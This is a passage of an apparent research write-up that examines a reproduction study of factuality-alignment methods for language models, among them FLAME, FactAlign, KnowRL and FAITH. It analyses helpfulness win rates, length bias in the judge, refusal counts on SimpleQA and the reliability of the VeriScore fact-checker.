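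If the variation between prompts is the same as in the FLAME pilot (a standard deviation of 15 points), both gains are more than twice their standard errors. These standard errors don't account for differences between training runs, and Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once.

The retraining also supports the claim that ordinary DPO makes biographies less accurate. Their precision fell by 2.3 points, close to the published 2.4. Precision also fell on the other two sets, including Alpaca Fact, where Lin and colleagues had found a gain.

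In the original experiments, though, most of FLAME's advantage on biographies came from using self-generated answers in SFT, whereas in the retraining most of it came from DPO. FLAME's retrained SFT model was only 0.7 points ahead of the ordinary one. DPO then lowered FLAME's precision by 0.4 points and the baseline's by 2.3, which added the other 1.9 points to FLAME's lead. This somewhat supports adding factuality pairs, although FLAME may also have lost less precision because it trained less on instruction-following pairs.

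### Where the helpfulness was lost

The retrained FLAME model won 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the baseline, while the original won 51.2%. With 805 prompts, 37.7% is about seven standard errors below 50%, so the choice of prompts can't explain the shortfall.

Most of the gap existed before DPO began. FLAME's SFT model won 19.3% of comparisons with the baseline, and the ordinary SFT model won 26.1%. The Bradley-Terry model lets us convert these win rates $p$ into differences in strength, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and compare the two stages:

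$$\text{gap after SFT} = \log\frac{0.261}{0.739} - \log\frac{0.193}{0.807} \approx 0.39, \qquad \text{gap after DPO} = -\log\frac{0.377}{0.623} \approx 0.50$$

On this scale, about three quarters of FLAME's final deficit came from SFT. DPO then raised FLAME's strength by 0.93 and the baseline's by 1.04, so training with factuality pairs improved helpfulness nearly as much as ordinary DPO did. The calculation is rough because it treats each model's strength as the same on every kind of prompt, but it suggests that the factuality pairs weren't the main cause of the deficit.

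The original models for scoring answers aren't public, so Amatya and colleagues had the 70B SFT model grade helpfulness and used a recovered version of a fact-checking model to score accuracy. They suggest that these substitutes may have contributed to the low win rate. But the scoring models are only used after SFT, so they can't explain a gap that existed before then.

The AlpacaEval judge also changed, because the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Lin and colleagues used is no longer available. With the new judge, the ordinary SFT model had a 26.1% win rate against the baseline, close to the published 27.1%. The change of judge is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless the new judge scores something about FLAME's answers especially low.

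The SFT data is a more likely cause. Amatya and colleagues left the 1,630 examples of graded answers out of FLAME's SFT set. Those examples are meant to teach judging, so leaving them out may not have made the model's replies less helpful. The omission could have caused problems later if this model graded the answers for FLAME's instruction-following pairs, but it isn't clear from the description which SFT model did the grading.

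The problem may instead be the self-generated answers, which make up most of FLAME's SFT set. Small differences in prompting or sampling could make them noticeably worse. Chen and colleagues had better results with self-generated answers. They sampled ten per prompt, trained on the most accurate one, and got a win rate of 51.0% against the starting model, with precision 10.9 points higher. But they started from a finished chat model, which already wrote in a helpful style.

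This one run with several replaced parts shows that developers who follow FLAME's published description may get a much less helpful model, but it can't show that FLAME always has this effect. The 70B retraining took 547 GPU hours, so a well-funded lab should be able to afford to repeat it with different random seeds and the missing SFT examples. Amatya and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all five methods about such discrepancies. When they published, only the researchers behind a method called FAITH had replied, so the FLAME team has not yet given an explanation.

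### Could the judge be penalizing justified brevity?

FLAME is meant to say less about obscure subjects, so a judge that favors detail and doesn't check facts could give it a low win rate even if its answers are no worse.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly length affects these comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. So a win rate of 37.7% could, in principle, come from brevity alone.

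To remove the effect of length, they fit a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the baseline, with overall strengths $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$. Their answers have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt. Leaving out the length term gives the adjusted win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

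With this adjustment, the win rate for the concise GPT-4 Turbo answers rose from 22.9% to 41.9%, and the rate for the detailed answers fell from 64.3% to 51.6%. The adjusted rates also match human votes on Chatbot Arena better: the rank correlation across models is 0.98, up from 0.94.

Adjusting for answer length raises the retrained FLAME model's win rate only from 37.7% to 38.6%, so shorter answers explain very little of the loss.

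The length adjustment can't rule out a bias toward detail among answers of the same length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates a win rate into how desirable an answer is and how much information it contains. A FLAME answer could be as long as the baseline's but contain fewer names and dates, and the judge might still mark it down. A closer match to Arena votes doesn't rule out this bias either, since Dubois and colleagues note that Arena users may pay more attention to surface features than to factuality.

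But even a strong bias toward detail would struggle to explain a loss this large. Only 253 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts are fact-seeking. If FLAME tied with the baseline on all the others, its win rate $w$ on fact-seeking prompts would have to satisfy

$$\frac{253\,w + 552 \times 0.5}{805} = 0.377$$

which gives $w \approx 0.11$. FLAME would have to lose 89% of those comparisons just for leaving out doubtful details. It is more likely that its answers also got worse on stories, advice and other prompts where caution about facts isn't a good excuse. A breakdown of the win rate by type of prompt would settle the question, but Amatya and colleagues don't give one.

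### Adding each method to a model that is already aligned

The five methods originally used different models and tests, so Amatya and colleagues also applied them all to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The methods were FLAME, Huang and Chen's FactAlign, the online method of Chen and colleagues, and two methods for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL rewards correct answers most and refusals more than wrong answers. FAITH adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

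The next table gives VeriScore precision for long answers. True claims that don't address the prompt get no credit in the columns marked "relevant only".

| Model | Biography | Biography, relevant only | Alpaca Fact | Alpaca Fact, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
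| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method improved results substantially. Two of the gains on biographies are statistically significant, but neither is very meaningful. FAITH's higher precision, when only relevant claims count, comes from answers of about three words. These answers contain 0.4 correct claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the starting model. FAITH's SFT data consists of short answers to quiz questions, which is probably why the model stopped writing biographies.

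The other gain was for Chen and colleagues' method, whose F1@20 for relevant claims rose from 32.5% to 34.2%. The target of 20 is the median number of claims per answer in an earlier set of models. When Amatya and colleagues updated that set, the median rose to 23, and the gain was no longer significant.

The short questions show a benefit that the usual scores conceal. These are the results for 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers:

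| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 154 | 812 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 52 | 534 | 414 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 |

FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers than the starting model and only two fewer correct ones. This improvement is modest but useful, and it is larger than two standard errors even if we ignore that both models answered the same questions. By accuracy alone, FLAME looks slightly worse than the starting model, and Chen and colleagues' method looks best even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

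#### What the common test leaves open

Lin and colleagues claim that FLAME is a better way to align a pretrained model than ordinary SFT and DPO. Testing that claim requires comparing two models trained from the same pretrained model, as in the 70B experiment. The common test instead started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's own SFT and preference training. It therefore shows the effect of adding FLAME after ordinary alignment, not whether FLAME should replace it. The test also had no control model with the same amount of extra helpfulness training.

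The test also didn't use FLAME's usual training data. Amatya and colleagues reused the SFT answers from the 70B experiment, so the 8B model learned from text written by people and by Llama-2 70B. This text is off-policy for the 8B model, and FLAME was designed to avoid off-policy text on fact-seeking prompts. After adjusting for length, the trained model scored slightly worse than the starting model on FLAME's own factuality reward. The training may not have worked properly in this setting, in which case the test is weak evidence about whether the reward was good.

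Amatya and colleagues also used lighter training than the original work, updating small add-on adapters instead of all the model's parameters. They ran Chen and colleagues' method for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. In their first run, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, compared with about 20 points on each in the original work with the same starting model. They acknowledge that this did not test the full method.

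### FactAlign and its general data

Amatya and colleagues tested the FactAlign model that Huang and Chen had released. On 190 factual questions, its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher than that of the Llama 3 8B model it started from, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2. Its answers contained 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. The published gain was 7.3 points, so the improvement seems real but smaller than reported.

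Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds, as Huang and Chen had, but left out the general preference data. F1@100 fell by 2.6 points (interval 0.9 to 4.5) instead of rising. They conclude that FactAlign's gain depends on the data mixture as well as the loss function.

Amatya and colleagues' result agrees with Huang and Chen's own run without the general data. But Amatya and colleagues didn't retrain with both kinds of data, so their result isn't a failed reproduction of the complete method.

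### Offline and online training

In the common test, none of the three online or two offline methods clearly improved on the starting model, although Chen and colleagues argue for online training. The later training stage also changed little compared with SFT alone, moving accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than 3.

This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the methods also used different data and rewards, and at least one of the online methods got only a fraction of its usual training. Huang and Chen found that F1@100 rose from 77.1% after one round to 86.5% after three rounds with newly sampled answers, while repeating the same data made the model worse. But each round also added new prompts, so the newer samples may not explain the whole gain.

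The advantage Chen and colleagues found for online training was mainly in win rates. The common test didn't measure win rates, so its results also conflict less with theirs than they appear to.

### How far the accuracy scores can be trusted

VeriScore gives credit for any claim that the evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant to the request. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1. Another request, about a humorist named Shaolin, led to a history of the Shaolin Temple.

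Such claims appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from every model that wrote at length, including the starting model. Counting only relevant claims lowered these models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact. On biographies, it also moved FLAME from slightly below the starting model to slightly above. Neither gap between the two models is significant, but the 2.4-point shift is about as large as FLAME's gain at 70B.

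The source of evidence affects scores even more. Precision fell by about 20 points when Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, with the starting model dropping from 35.1% to 14.0%. Under web search, the models that wrote full biographies had all scored within about 7 points of each other. FLAME and the method from Chen and colleagues also moved above the starting model when Wikipedia was used. FLAME's original tests relied on Wikipedia, so the choice of evidence may explain part of the difference between its 70B result and its result in the common test.

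Several other choices can change a score without any change in the model:

- Two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the same answers.
- FAITH's precision on Alpaca Fact is 10.1% if answers without claims count as zero, and 78.1% if they don't count at all.
- A newly generated version of the FactAlign test questions shifted scores by about 19 points for the same model.
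- A different judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although the largest losses remained.

Leaving out refusals can be just as misleading. When Amatya and colleagues checked the released KnowRL model on SimpleQA, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But the model now declined 93% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

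#### Checking the checker

To check the automated labels, two of the researchers independently judged whether the evidence supported each of 300 claims, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time.

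VeriScore's mistakes were mostly in one direction. The researchers confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for all claims, the true precision would be roughly

$$0.97\,f + 0.35\,(1-f) = 0.35 + 0.62\,f$$

where $f$ is the measured precision. The starting model's 35% on biographies would then correspond to about 57%, and a measured gap of 10 points between two models would be a real gap of about 6. This is only a rough correction, because it relies on the claims that were clear enough for both researchers to agree on, and the error rates may differ between models.

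The relevance filter also removed too much. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim, but with only 55% of its removals. The filter lowers precision by 4 to 15 points, so irrelevant claims inflate precision by less than that.
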